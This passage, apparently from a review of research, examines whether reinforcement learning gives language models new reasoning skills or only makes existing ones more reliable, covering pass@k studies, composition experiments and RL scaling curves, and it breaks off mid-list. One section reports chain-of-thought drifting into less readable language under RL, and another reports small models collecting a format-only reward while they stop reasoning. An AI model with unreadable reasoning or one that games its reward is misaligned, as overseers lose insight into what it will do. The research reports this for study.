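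The ratio of 175 losses to 48 gains makes RL look worse than it was, because the starting model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, leaving only 841 to gain. The ProRL model lost about 7 percent of the solved questions and gained about 6 percent of the rest, so the two rates were nearly equal. Some of the 841 may also have faulty answer keys, which would make them impossible to gain.

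The results for single puzzles varied a great deal:

- On a graph-colouring task, ProRL raised pass@1 from 12 to 96 percent. With 2,048 attempts both models reached 100 percent, so the gain was in reliability alone.
- On a task about counting animals' legs, pass@1 rose from 4 to 28 percent. At 1,024 attempts, however, the starting model solved 40 percent and the ProRL model 30 percent.
- On three other tasks, including a harder graph-colouring task and a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

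ProRL widened coverage on some tasks but not in general. Training for more steps does not by itself guarantee wider coverage. When Wu and colleagues tracked an ordinary DAPO run on the same starting model, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0 to 79.7 percent over 300 steps. ProRL's varied tasks and resets may explain the difference, but no experiment here separates their effect from that of longer training.

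*BroRL* (2025) accepts ProRL's claim about longer training and proposes also making more attempts at each problem during training. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that making 32 attempts instead of 8 gave a small improvement.

The dispute has already led at least one team to cancel plans for a longer RL run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of RL training, describes the team's test, in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The RL model solved 19, and none of the ten that the base model had failed to solve. The account acknowledges that 30 problems is a small test and that the team never tried ProRL's recipe, which might have given a different result.

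### Why one attempt may be the right test

A user normally gets one answer. If nobody can tell which of 256 answers is correct, the base model's extra coverage doesn't help that user, while raising first-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent makes an unusable tool useful. Choosing the most common answer doesn't solve the base model's problem, because a correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts will be outvoted.

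Gains in reliability also compound over long jobs. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 20-step job without error about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the job about 82 percent of the time. So even if RL only makes each step more reliable, the model can then do work that it usually failed at before.

Yue and colleagues accept much of this. Their project page says that RL is useful because it makes sampling more efficient, and that they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its usefulness. In their results, pass@1 on the 821 held-out problems after training was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. This suggests that sharpening, which only makes existing solutions reliable, could more than double that score before reaching the base model's limit.

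Coverage still matters for predicting what future training can achieve. If RL can only make a model more reliable on problems the base model can already sometimes solve, then progress on other problems has to come from better base models.

### Coverage that moves both ways

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether coverage rises or falls across several models and tests at once. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been through instruction tuning, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They also trained a second Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 programming tasks. Each run lasted 200 GRPO steps. The table gives pass@1024:

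| Test | Qwen, base | Qwen, maths RL | Qwen, maths and code RL | Gemma, start | Gemma, maths RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
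| BoxNet (planning) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Coverage in mathematics fell in seven of nine comparisons, although pass@1 rose in all nine. On BoxNet, where a model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, coverage rose in every run. The BoxNet score of the Qwen model trained only on mathematics rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Gemma solved more of the puzzles after training, but its pass@1 fell from 9.1 to 7.3 percent because it succeeded less often on the puzzles it could solve before.

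Several of these changes are too small to mean much. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 after mathematics training comes from two problems. In 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved one of them three times and the other once, so another 1,024 attempts could easily have reversed the result. Its rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a model can score near 100 percent after 1,024 attempts by guessing.

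Some individual problems give much stronger evidence, in both directions, because chance can't explain such large changes. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, the model failed every time because all of its programs were too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model never succeeded and the same trained model succeeded 74 times. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma had no successes before training and 749 after.

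### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To find out what had changed, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from the base Qwen model and from the version trained on mathematics. A second language model described the main strategy of each response, then grouped the responses by strategy with no indication of which model had written them. Two responses counted as using different strategies if they relied on different ideas, such as algebra and a search through all cases, but not if they differed only in notation or arithmetic mistakes.

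After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used one of them, binary search, in all 16 responses. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On another question, the base model compared pairs of positions directly every time, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of 16 responses.

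That 12.7 percent does not measure how many strategies the trained model invented, because 16 responses can miss strategies the base model already uses. If the base model uses a strategy 5 percent of the time, 16 responses will miss it 44 percent of the time. A second batch of 16 from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first. Even in the binary-search case, the base model could use binary search on up to 17 percent of its attempts and still have a 5 percent chance of never showing it in 16. The trained model clearly did use some strategies much more than the base model, and others much less.

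Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model on this observation. It splits every response into two stages, in which the language model first picks a strategy *z* for the problem *x* and then works out an answer *y*:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Training favours strategies that worked on the training problems, and the preference carries over to new problems that resemble them. Let *S* be the set of strategies that training favours on a new problem, and *M* the set that actually work there. If the language model carries out every strategy perfectly, and training runs to its end with almost no penalty for drift, the chance of success becomes

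π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

where π₀ gives the base model's probabilities. In words, the trained model drops every strategy outside *S* and keeps the others in their old proportions.

For example, suppose that on a new problem the base model tries algebra 70 percent of the time, a search through all cases 29 percent and a symmetry argument 1 percent. If training has favoured algebra and symmetry, the model stops searching. On a problem where only a search works, its success rate falls from 29 percent to zero, and more attempts won't help. On a problem where only symmetry works, the success rate rises from 1 percent to 1 in 30, or about 3.3 percent, if training has favoured searching and symmetry. It rises to 100 percent if training has favoured symmetry alone.

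The effect on coverage depends mostly on problems that the base model solves about once in the allowed number of attempts. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, while pass@1 rises by only one percentage point. If training lowers the rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, these changes are reversed. The same model can improve on some problems and get worse on others in this way without any new strategy appearing.

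This could reconcile most of the conflicting results. In mathematics, strong base models already solve nearly every problem within a thousand attempts, so training has much more room to lower coverage than to raise it. On BoxNet and some of ProRL's puzzles, the base model rarely succeeds, so training can make many rare successes more common. Different training tasks favour different strategies, which would explain why Qwen's coverage on CodeContests rose slightly after mathematics training and fell when the training also included code.

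*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) provides separate evidence that RL training changes the choice of strategy most. It compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B and an RL-trained version of it gave to each token in solutions written by each model. On all six tests, the probabilities differed more before the first complete calculation than during the later working, whichever model had written the solution.

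However, the two-stage model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it could not have shown RL creating a new one. It shows that changing the proportions of those strategies is enough to produce gains and losses like those observed, but other changes may also occur in real training. The formula also assumes that the language model carries out every strategy without error, while much of what RL improves may be how well the model carries them out.

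### What pass@k can establish

If a base model solves a problem with sound reasoning within *k* attempts, RL was not necessary for that solution. This is the firmest conclusion that pass@k supports, and researchers have used it to correct several claims that RL produced new abilities. For instance, Nvidia's AceReason team reported that its RL model had solved four AIME 2024 problems that the starting model had failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues gave the starting model more attempts, it solved three of the four within 1,024 and the last after 5,120.

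The reverse conclusion is weaker, because no number of failures proves that a success rate is zero. After 1,024 failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is about 0.29 percent. Gemma learned to solve the BoxNet puzzle in 73 percent of attempts, so its success rate on that puzzle rose at least 250-fold.

The distinction between sharpening and discovery stops being useful when the untrained model finds a solution only very rarely. Training typically makes 8 to 64 attempts at a question each time it comes up, so a solution that appears once in 5,120 attempts would rarely appear during training on that question. A model that later finds it within 64 attempts has probably learned something from other problems that carries over. This is sharpening by the strict definition, but that definition groups a very large change with making a common answer slightly more common. Yue and colleagues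 draw the line by whether RL could feasibly find the solution. On their page, they suggest that RL might find a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000, given millions of samples, but would be very unlikely to find one with a probability of one in ten billion.

Pass@k also ignores how a model solves a problem. A base model that solves it by trying every case gets the same credit as a trained model that solves it with a short proof, although the trained model may have a new skill. A base model's failures can also come from the prompt or the format, as many did in the gene-ranking task.

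Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue reported that a preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a much stronger model from the French company Mistral, gave the same result. Yue was more cautious in the talk than in the paper, saying that RL in the open-source community "may not yet" have produced discoveries like AlphaGo's famous 37th move, and that it "rarely" extends what a model can do. Yue and colleagues don't rule out that larger models and more training data would change the outcome. Pass@k also can't show why a base model succeeds on a problem, which is one reason some researchers build tasks that require a skill they know the model lacks.

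## Experiments where the starting skills are known

Nobody can list everything a commercial model saw in pretraining, so some researchers build tasks around made-up functions or people that appear in no web text. They teach the model a chosen set of component skills, then apply RL to problems that none of those skills solves alone. Most of these experiments study composition, which means combining known skills to solve such problems.

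### Chaining string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the code of one function at a time and worked out its output on sample strings. The researchers kept the correct responses, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. The model therefore had to remember what each function did.

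For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". If func_14 writes every letter twice, the answer to the depth-2 problem func_14(func_16("tiheass")) is "ttiihheeaass". A model that applies the functions in the wrong order gets "tiheas". A depth-3 problem might also remove the vowels from the correct answer, which leaves "tthhss".

In the second stage, the model saw only the names and received a reward of 1 for the correct final string and 0 for anything else. It practised combining one set of functions, and the test used combinations of the others, which it had learned only singly. The researchers compared three versions of this stage:

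| Second stage of training | Correct at depth 2 | Correct at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers at depth 2 | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on depth 2 | 64% | 27% |

RL on depth 2 also raised the score at depth 4 to about 15 percent, although the model never trained on anything deeper than 2. But the score falls faster with depth than it would if errors were independent. In that case, a score of 64 percent at depth 2 would mean 80 percent accuracy per function, which would give 51 percent at depth 3 and 41 percent at depth 4.

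The supervised method in this comparison is weak. It trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts, which were rare at the start, and makes no use of the failed ones. Its poor result doesn't show that training the model to imitate well-written solutions would fail too.

At low depth, the starting model nearly caught up with the trained model when given many attempts, similar to what Yue and colleagues found. At depth 5, the trained model's lead instead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that comparisons on familiar tests miss new skills because the base models already solve most of the problems, leaving little for them to learn from RL.

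RL on depth 2 also changed the model's errors at depth 3. The starting model mostly failed by ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they were nested. After RL, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common error was getting a single function wrong. This is good evidence that the model learned to handle nesting, but it may have been relearning it, because the experiment controlled only what the model knew about each function. Llama had surely seen nested function calls in ordinary code, and a first stage made up entirely of single functions could have taught it to disregard nesting.

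Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) reduce this doubt by controlling the pretraining too. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements and then applied RL with a pass/fail reward on the final answer. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped only early on.

### What happens when a component is missing

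Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. They taught a model the basics of both tasks and then trained it with RL only on the string task. Its score on three-number puzzles rose from about 17 to 35 percent. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

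Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested this dependence more thoroughly in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), using biographies of invented people. They studied two skills, recalling facts from training and using new facts given in the prompt, and combined questions required both. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor, the model might read in the prompt who the editor is, but have to recall from training who the partner is and what the partner does.

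The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in several ways and tested it on combined questions about other people. Some questions followed the same chain of relations as the training questions, some linked familiar relations in a new order, and some included a relation that no training question had used.

| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on each skill separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
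| The same skills, then RL on single-skill questions | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| The same skills, then RL on combined questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| SFT on a mixture of single-skill and combined questions | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |
| SFT on combined questions only | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

RL on 12,800 combined questions roughly doubled the score on every kind of question. When the researchers started from a model that had learned only one of the two skills, the same RL did not produce comparable generalisation. They conclude that RL teaches a model to combine skills in new ways only if it already has those skills.

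What the model had learned before RL also affected coverage. If it had learned both skills separately, the RL-trained model still led the starting model at 512 attempts per question, which looked like discovery. If it had instead learned from combined questions, the starting model caught up within 32 attempts, so the same RL method looked like sharpening.

The table also weakens the paper's claim that RL is necessary for generalisation. SFT on a mixture of all the questions came within 8 points of RL on new relations and did better on the other two kinds of question. In a repeat with Llama-3.2-1B, learning the skills separately before RL gave better results on new relations (36.9 percent against 17.1) but worse results on familiar and new chains. Learning the skills separately first therefore helps most on relations the model has not been trained on.

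### Training on parts or on whole tasks

In the biography experiment, RL on single-skill questions barely helped with combined ones. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics. RL often raised accuracy on isolated skills above 69 percent, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the training set, which contained no problems that rewarded combining skills.

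*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training directly, using operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a multi-step task, it might then have to delete the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The grader checks only the final list.

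The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on either single-step or multi-step tasks, using the same number of training steps for each. Training on single-step tasks improved performance on those tasks but did little for multi-step ones, while training on multi-step tasks improved both. The difference was greatest for a tree whose construction splits into branches and later merges their results. Every model could do the individual steps almost perfectly, yet the score of the model trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero as the trees grew. Even the model trained on whole trees did much worse on larger ones.

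Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. If ε is the error rate on single steps as they appear in training, He and colleagues prove that

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C · ε

C measures how poorly the single-step training covers the situations that arise during the whole task, and it is never smaller than the number of steps. With 30 steps, a 2 percent error rate and perfect coverage, the model is guaranteed to fail at most 60 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, it would fail 45 percent of the time. If some situations are rare in single-step training, C is larger and the guarantee may be useless. Conversely, a model that usually completes long tasks must usually get the first step right, so it will also do well on single steps of that kind.

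The same study includes a stronger supervised comparison than the string experiment did. The researchers trained a model to imitate correct step-by-step solutions written by a program. This model did well on problems of the sizes used in training but much worse on larger ones, where RL held up better.

### What Countdown models learn first

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown to find out which combinations RL teaches first. With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They replaced the numbers with letters and merged expressions that amount to the same calculation, which left 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. They built a training set with a similar number of puzzles for most patterns, because a widely used older one was mostly simple addition and subtraction.

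They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on puzzles with three and four numbers. The smallest model's pass@32 on four-number puzzles rose from about zero to 94 percent. It also solved 68 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 percent of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts, although it had trained on neither.

The models first mastered patterns that split the work evenly. They had more trouble when most of the work came after the main operator. The table shows how often a solution was correct when the main operator was division:

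| Shape of the solution | Example | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A − B) / (C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| More work on the left | (A / B − C) / D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| More work on the right | A / (B − C / D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

A model writes from left to right, so in the last row it has to commit to dividing A before writing the calculation that A will be divided by. Park and colleagues tested this explanation by having a model write the operator first, as in div(A, B), so that every pattern required the same planning. The gap between left and right mostly disappeared. A model trained with SFT learned the four-number patterns in the opposite order, which suggests that the order comes from RL and not from the puzzles. The evidence for a lasting weakness is strong only for the smallest model. For the larger ones, the gap was smaller than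 the variation between training runs.

In Countdown, RL also taught the model a combination it had not practiced. The researchers removed the pattern A / B + C and 14 related patterns, including A / (B + C) + D, from the training set. The base model never used A / (B + C) + D correctly in about 10,000 attempts at puzzles that called for it. After RL on the other patterns, the model used it correctly 619 times in the same number of attempts. That is only about 6 percent, but the base model's success rate was almost certainly below 0.03 percent. The base model did sometimes write this pattern on the wrong puzzles, so RL mainly taught it when to use the pattern.

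### How training starts when success is near zero

All these results depend on the model sometimes succeeding during training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies tasks on which the model never succeeds at first. The paper introduces DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems that includes families no pretrained model solved even in many attempts. After a long period with almost no reward, accuracy on such families suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent. A developer who stopped the run during that period would have concluded that RL could not teach the task.

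Ordinary pass/fail training did not achieve this on its own. The researchers tried a warm-up phase with partial credit, a curriculum that moved from easier to harder problems, reuse of earlier attempts, and checks while the model was working. Partial credit and easier problems both give GRPO a signal before the model fully solves any of the hard ones, and reusing earlier attempts lets the model learn more than once from a rare success.

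Partial credit can also keep a model from improving. In Park and colleagues' Countdown runs, the reward was 0.1 for a correct format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. The smaller models often learned to get only the format reward and stopped reasoning altogether, and some runs never recovered. Starting with 16 attempts per puzzle instead of 4 helped the smallest model get past this. At its initial success rate of 2 percent on three-number puzzles, the extra attempts raised the chance of at least one correct answer per puzzle from about 8 to 28 percent.

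Easy problems don't always help either. When the researchers trained the smallest model only on three-number puzzles, all three runs failed, but all three succeeded with only four-number puzzles. All three runs also failed when the researchers left out the patterns with most of the work on the right. With a random half of the patterns, all three runs succeeded, but with a random 30 percent, only one did. These results suggest that variety and some hard problems are important, though there were only three runs of each kind. The failure on three-number puzzles isn't evidence against curricula, because a proper curriculum would have moved on from the easy puzzles.

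Exposing a model to a skill before RL may be the most reliable way to start, but researchers disagree about whether RL needs it. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When SFT had included chains of two problems, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. When SFT had included no chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem alone. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues used easier RL problems. They trained on chains of two, which their model sometimes got right by chance, while the algebra model had to start with chains of at least three.

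*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports an even more pessimistic result. In experiments where models of up to 32 billion weights wrote small programs, RL preserved the depth of composition that SFT had taught but did not increase it. A handful of SFT examples without shortcuts was enough to teach composition, but ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts did not.

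*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found that RL widens coverage only on tasks that pretraining has not covered heavily and that are just within the model's reach, which could reconcile these results. Chains of two string functions met both conditions. Chains of three algebra problems were probably out of reach for a model that had never seen a chain. Cheng, Yin and colleagues object that such studies often test novelty too narrowly, by counting longer chains of a few arithmetic operations as new skills.

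### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

RL on an unfamiliar task may also change the language a model reasons in. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that when a grader checks only the final answer, the wording of the chain of thought can drift arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the score. In SFT the drift has a finite limit, because the model imitates a fixed set of texts.

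The proof shows only what could happen, so the researchers also trained three small base models on GSM8K, with five RL runs and five SFT runs for each. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at various points and gave the beginning, without the question, to three other models. They scored the reasoning as more readable the more often those models guessed the answer that the trained model went on to give.

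| Base model | Correct before training | After RL | Readability of RL reasoning compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | Lower |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | Lower |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | About the same |

The scores before training count a correct answer at the beginning or the end of a response, because the base models tended to answer the question and then make up new questions. Qwen often had the right answer and mainly needed to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma usually failed even with two worked examples in the prompt, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when RL has to teach a task that the base model can't be prompted to do. The difference in readability remained when they compared RL and SFT models with similar accuracy. Models from separate RL runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models from separate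 SFT runs, which suggests that each RL run had drifted in its own direction.

This is an early result from three models and one test. Qwen differs from the other two in its pretraining as well as in its starting score, and either could explain why it didn't drift. Llama's starting score of 8 percent is far from zero, so its gain could be sharpening.

The paper's broadest claim is that developers cannot limit drift without limiting the reward. This claim follows partly from the paper's definition of drift, which covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. A model that always gives the same correct answer counts as having drifted very far, even if its reasoning is clear. DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero is better evidence of a trade-off. The model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and when DeepSeek discouraged this, the text became easier to read but performance fell. This trade-off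 matters to developers who read a model's reasoning to find out what it will do.

### From toy tasks to real ones

The best evidence that composition training works outside toy tasks comes from mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, and trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on them. On chains of three problems, the smallest model scored 69.4 percent, compared with 40.3 percent after RL on the separate problems. The largest scored 78.4 percent, compared with 58.5. Scores on standard tests also rose. However, nobody knows what these models had seen in pretraining, and RL can improve a model that already solves 40 percent of the chains just by making solutions it can already produce more likely.

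He and colleagues found the same advantage for training on whole tasks in a small test on software tools. RL on requests needing one tool call did not generalise well to those needing several, while RL on the longer requests worked for both. Park and colleagues looked for the Countdown pattern in a 32-billion-weight model that writes formal proofs. Proofs with most of the work in the second part made up 35 percent of the model's SFT examples, but 29 percent of its own proofs on the same kind of problem after RL. This fits the Countdown result, but the researchers had no copy of the model from before RL, so the change may have come from SFT.

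The general lesson that models should practise whole tasks during RL therefore has some support from real tasks, but the exact scores and thresholds probably don't carry over. In the toy tasks, researchers can list every component skill, test each one and generate unlimited problems at any depth. A developer training a model to do medical coding can't easily tell whether it fails because it lacks a fact, misreads the record or can't combine the two, and each problem needs a different remedy.

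Experiments on small models may also underestimate RL. A large commercial model was trained on many examples of people combining skills, so it may already have the exposure that the algebra model lacked. It will also succeed by chance more often, which gives RL more successful attempts to reinforce.

Missing components will probably remain a problem at any model size. When He and colleagues tested their trained models on tasks that needed skills absent from the training, such as calculations in several dimensions, scores rose only modestly. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether RL could teach the components and their combination together, but they expect random exploration to be a very inefficient way to find a complex skill from scratch. On current evidence, a developer whose model lacks a necessary fact or operation will probably need to supply it through pretraining or SFT before RL.

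## How gains grow with computing power

Once a model has the component skills for a task, a developer can try to raise its score further by training it for longer. The computing power this takes is usually measured in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). If Amodei is right, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning should add about the same number of points to the score.

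### The S-shaped curve

The first large systematic study of this question used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each of these 16 times after every 100 training steps. The average success rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

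R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the amount of RL computing so far, R(C) is the success rate at that point and R₀ is the success rate at the start. The researchers chose the other three numbers to fit the data:

- A is the ceiling, which the success rate would approach with unlimited training.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain.
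- B is the steepness. A higher B means that more of the gain comes close to the midpoint.

They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because scores rise quickly and less predictably in that period.

Their longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and used a combination of methods they call ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours put the ceiling at 64.5 percent, and the second half of the run followed that curve closely. Fitting the whole run gave 65.5 percent, within the two-point margin of error the researchers estimated from three repeated runs. Researchers normally use a power law for pretraining, but one fitted to the first half of this run did much worse, putting the ceiling at 100 percent.

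### What a doubling buys

The curve fitted to the longest run had a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70. After 20,000 GPU-hours, the model should have made 74 percent of its total gain, since 1 / (1 + (10,909 / 20,000)^1.70) is about 0.74.

| GPU-hours of RL | Share of the total gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | |
| 10,000 | 46% | 25 points |
| 20,000 | 74% | 27 points |
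| 40,000 | 90% | 16 points |
| 80,000 | 97% | 7 points |
| 160,000 | 99% | 2 points |

Doubling the training from 10,000 to 20,000 hours produces more than a quarter of the total gain. Doubling it from 80,000 to 160,000 hours produces about 2 percent and takes eight times as many extra hours, so each extra hour adds about a hundredth as much.

The table also shows that the forecast was easier than it sounds, because the model had already made 93 percent of its gain after 50,000 hours and the second half of the run could add little. The study's other forecasts were easier for the same reason. The researchers predicted a 45,000-hour run on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, from its first 16,000 hours, and several 16,000-hour runs from their first 8,000. By the fitted curves, the Scout run and the standard ScaleRL run had each made about 90 percent of their gain when the forecast began. These results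 are good evidence that a developer can tell when a run is nearly finished, but weaker evidence that a developer can predict the final score from the early part of a run.

### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the training method as well as on the model. These changes raised it by more than the margin of error:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise numbers in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
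| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 61% | 64.5% |
| Attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61% | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-weight model | 61% | 71% |

The first change fixed a mismatch between the program that generated the attempts and the one that updated the weights, which computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. Longer attempts and larger batches slowed progress at first and improved results only later, so a developer who compared short runs would have chosen the worse setting. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the computing power for RL.

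The formula that turns advantages into weight changes also affected the ceiling. Two newer formulas, CISPO and GSPO, gave ceilings well above DAPO's. Other choices, such as how the program averages over tokens, how it scales the advantages and whether it penalises long attempts, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Splitting a batch of fixed size into more attempts at fewer problems made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

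The line between the two groups is not firm, because a change that raises the ceiling of a weak method may only speed up a good one. Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their finished method, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. The ceilings stayed within about two points of one another, even when the researchers undid the precision fix or went back to DAPO.

With a weak method, more training can also make the model worse. The researchers' starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 percent of attempts were hitting the length limit. A method modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the score on the held-back problems was still rising. In this study, more RL reliably improved the model's skill only after the researchers had found a stable method,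 and mainly on problems like those in training.

### Straight lines and S-curves

In 2026 several developers described their results with a simpler, log-linear law:

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at some reference amount of computing, C_ref, and each tenfold increase in computing adds *b* points. Amodei described this pattern, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports it for pass@1 and pass@16 on training tasks, along with smooth gains on tasks the model was not trained on. Microsoft AI (2026) reports long, log-linear improvement from the RL method behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model. Meta's graphs show gains against training steps, not computing, though, and a step uses more computing if the attempts get longer.

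A short run can't show which law is right, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. In the ScaleRL example, the two doublings between 5,000 and 20,000 hours each added about 26 percent of the total gain. A straight line through those points would reach 100 percent of the gain at 40,000 hours and 126 percent at 80,000, while the S-curve gives 90 and 97 percent.

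Cheng and colleagues derived both laws from their two-stage model of strategies and answers. The possible error of each law grows with the square of the range it covers, and stays below 1 percent when the chance of picking a valid strategy changes by up to 30 points. When they extended two real runs to nearly twice the computing power used for the fit, one stayed closer to the straight line and the other bent like the S-curve. Gains cannot follow a straight line forever because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, but on a hard test they may not level off until much more computing power is used.

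Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used the log-linear law because most of their runs ended too early to reveal a ceiling. They trained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, to predict moves in human chess games. They then applied SFT, followed by RL on chess puzzles. The better a model had become at predicting human moves, the higher it scored after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A text model with 1 billion weights showed the same two patterns in mathematics, so the amount of RL needed for a given gain depends partly on pretraining.

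Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. With small budgets, nearly all of it should go to pretraining. As the budget grew, RL's best share for pass@1 rose from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million weights. For pass@16, RL barely helped the larger chess models, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. Meta's pass@16 result looks more favourable to RL, but it is weak evidence of wider coverage on new tasks because it comes from tasks the model had trained on.

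### Ord's argument that RL is expensive

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued in October 2025 that RL turns computing into capability at a poor rate. Ord, of the University of Oxford, started from the two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. One shows the model's AIME score rising with the amount of RL, and the other shows it rising with the amount of inference, meaning the computing that the finished model uses to answer. The argument has five steps:

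1. With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent. With 100 times as much RL, it rose only from about 33 to 66 percent.
2. At that rate, RL would need to grow about 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20 to 80 percent. OpenAI's next model, o3, fits this estimate: over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, counting o1's training, the score went from about 26 to 88 percent.
3. Ten times as much RL is therefore worth about as much as three times as much inference.
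4. Earlier research suggests that 100 times as much pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, is worth about 1,000 times as much inference. By the exchange rate in step 3, RL would have to grow a millionfold to match it.
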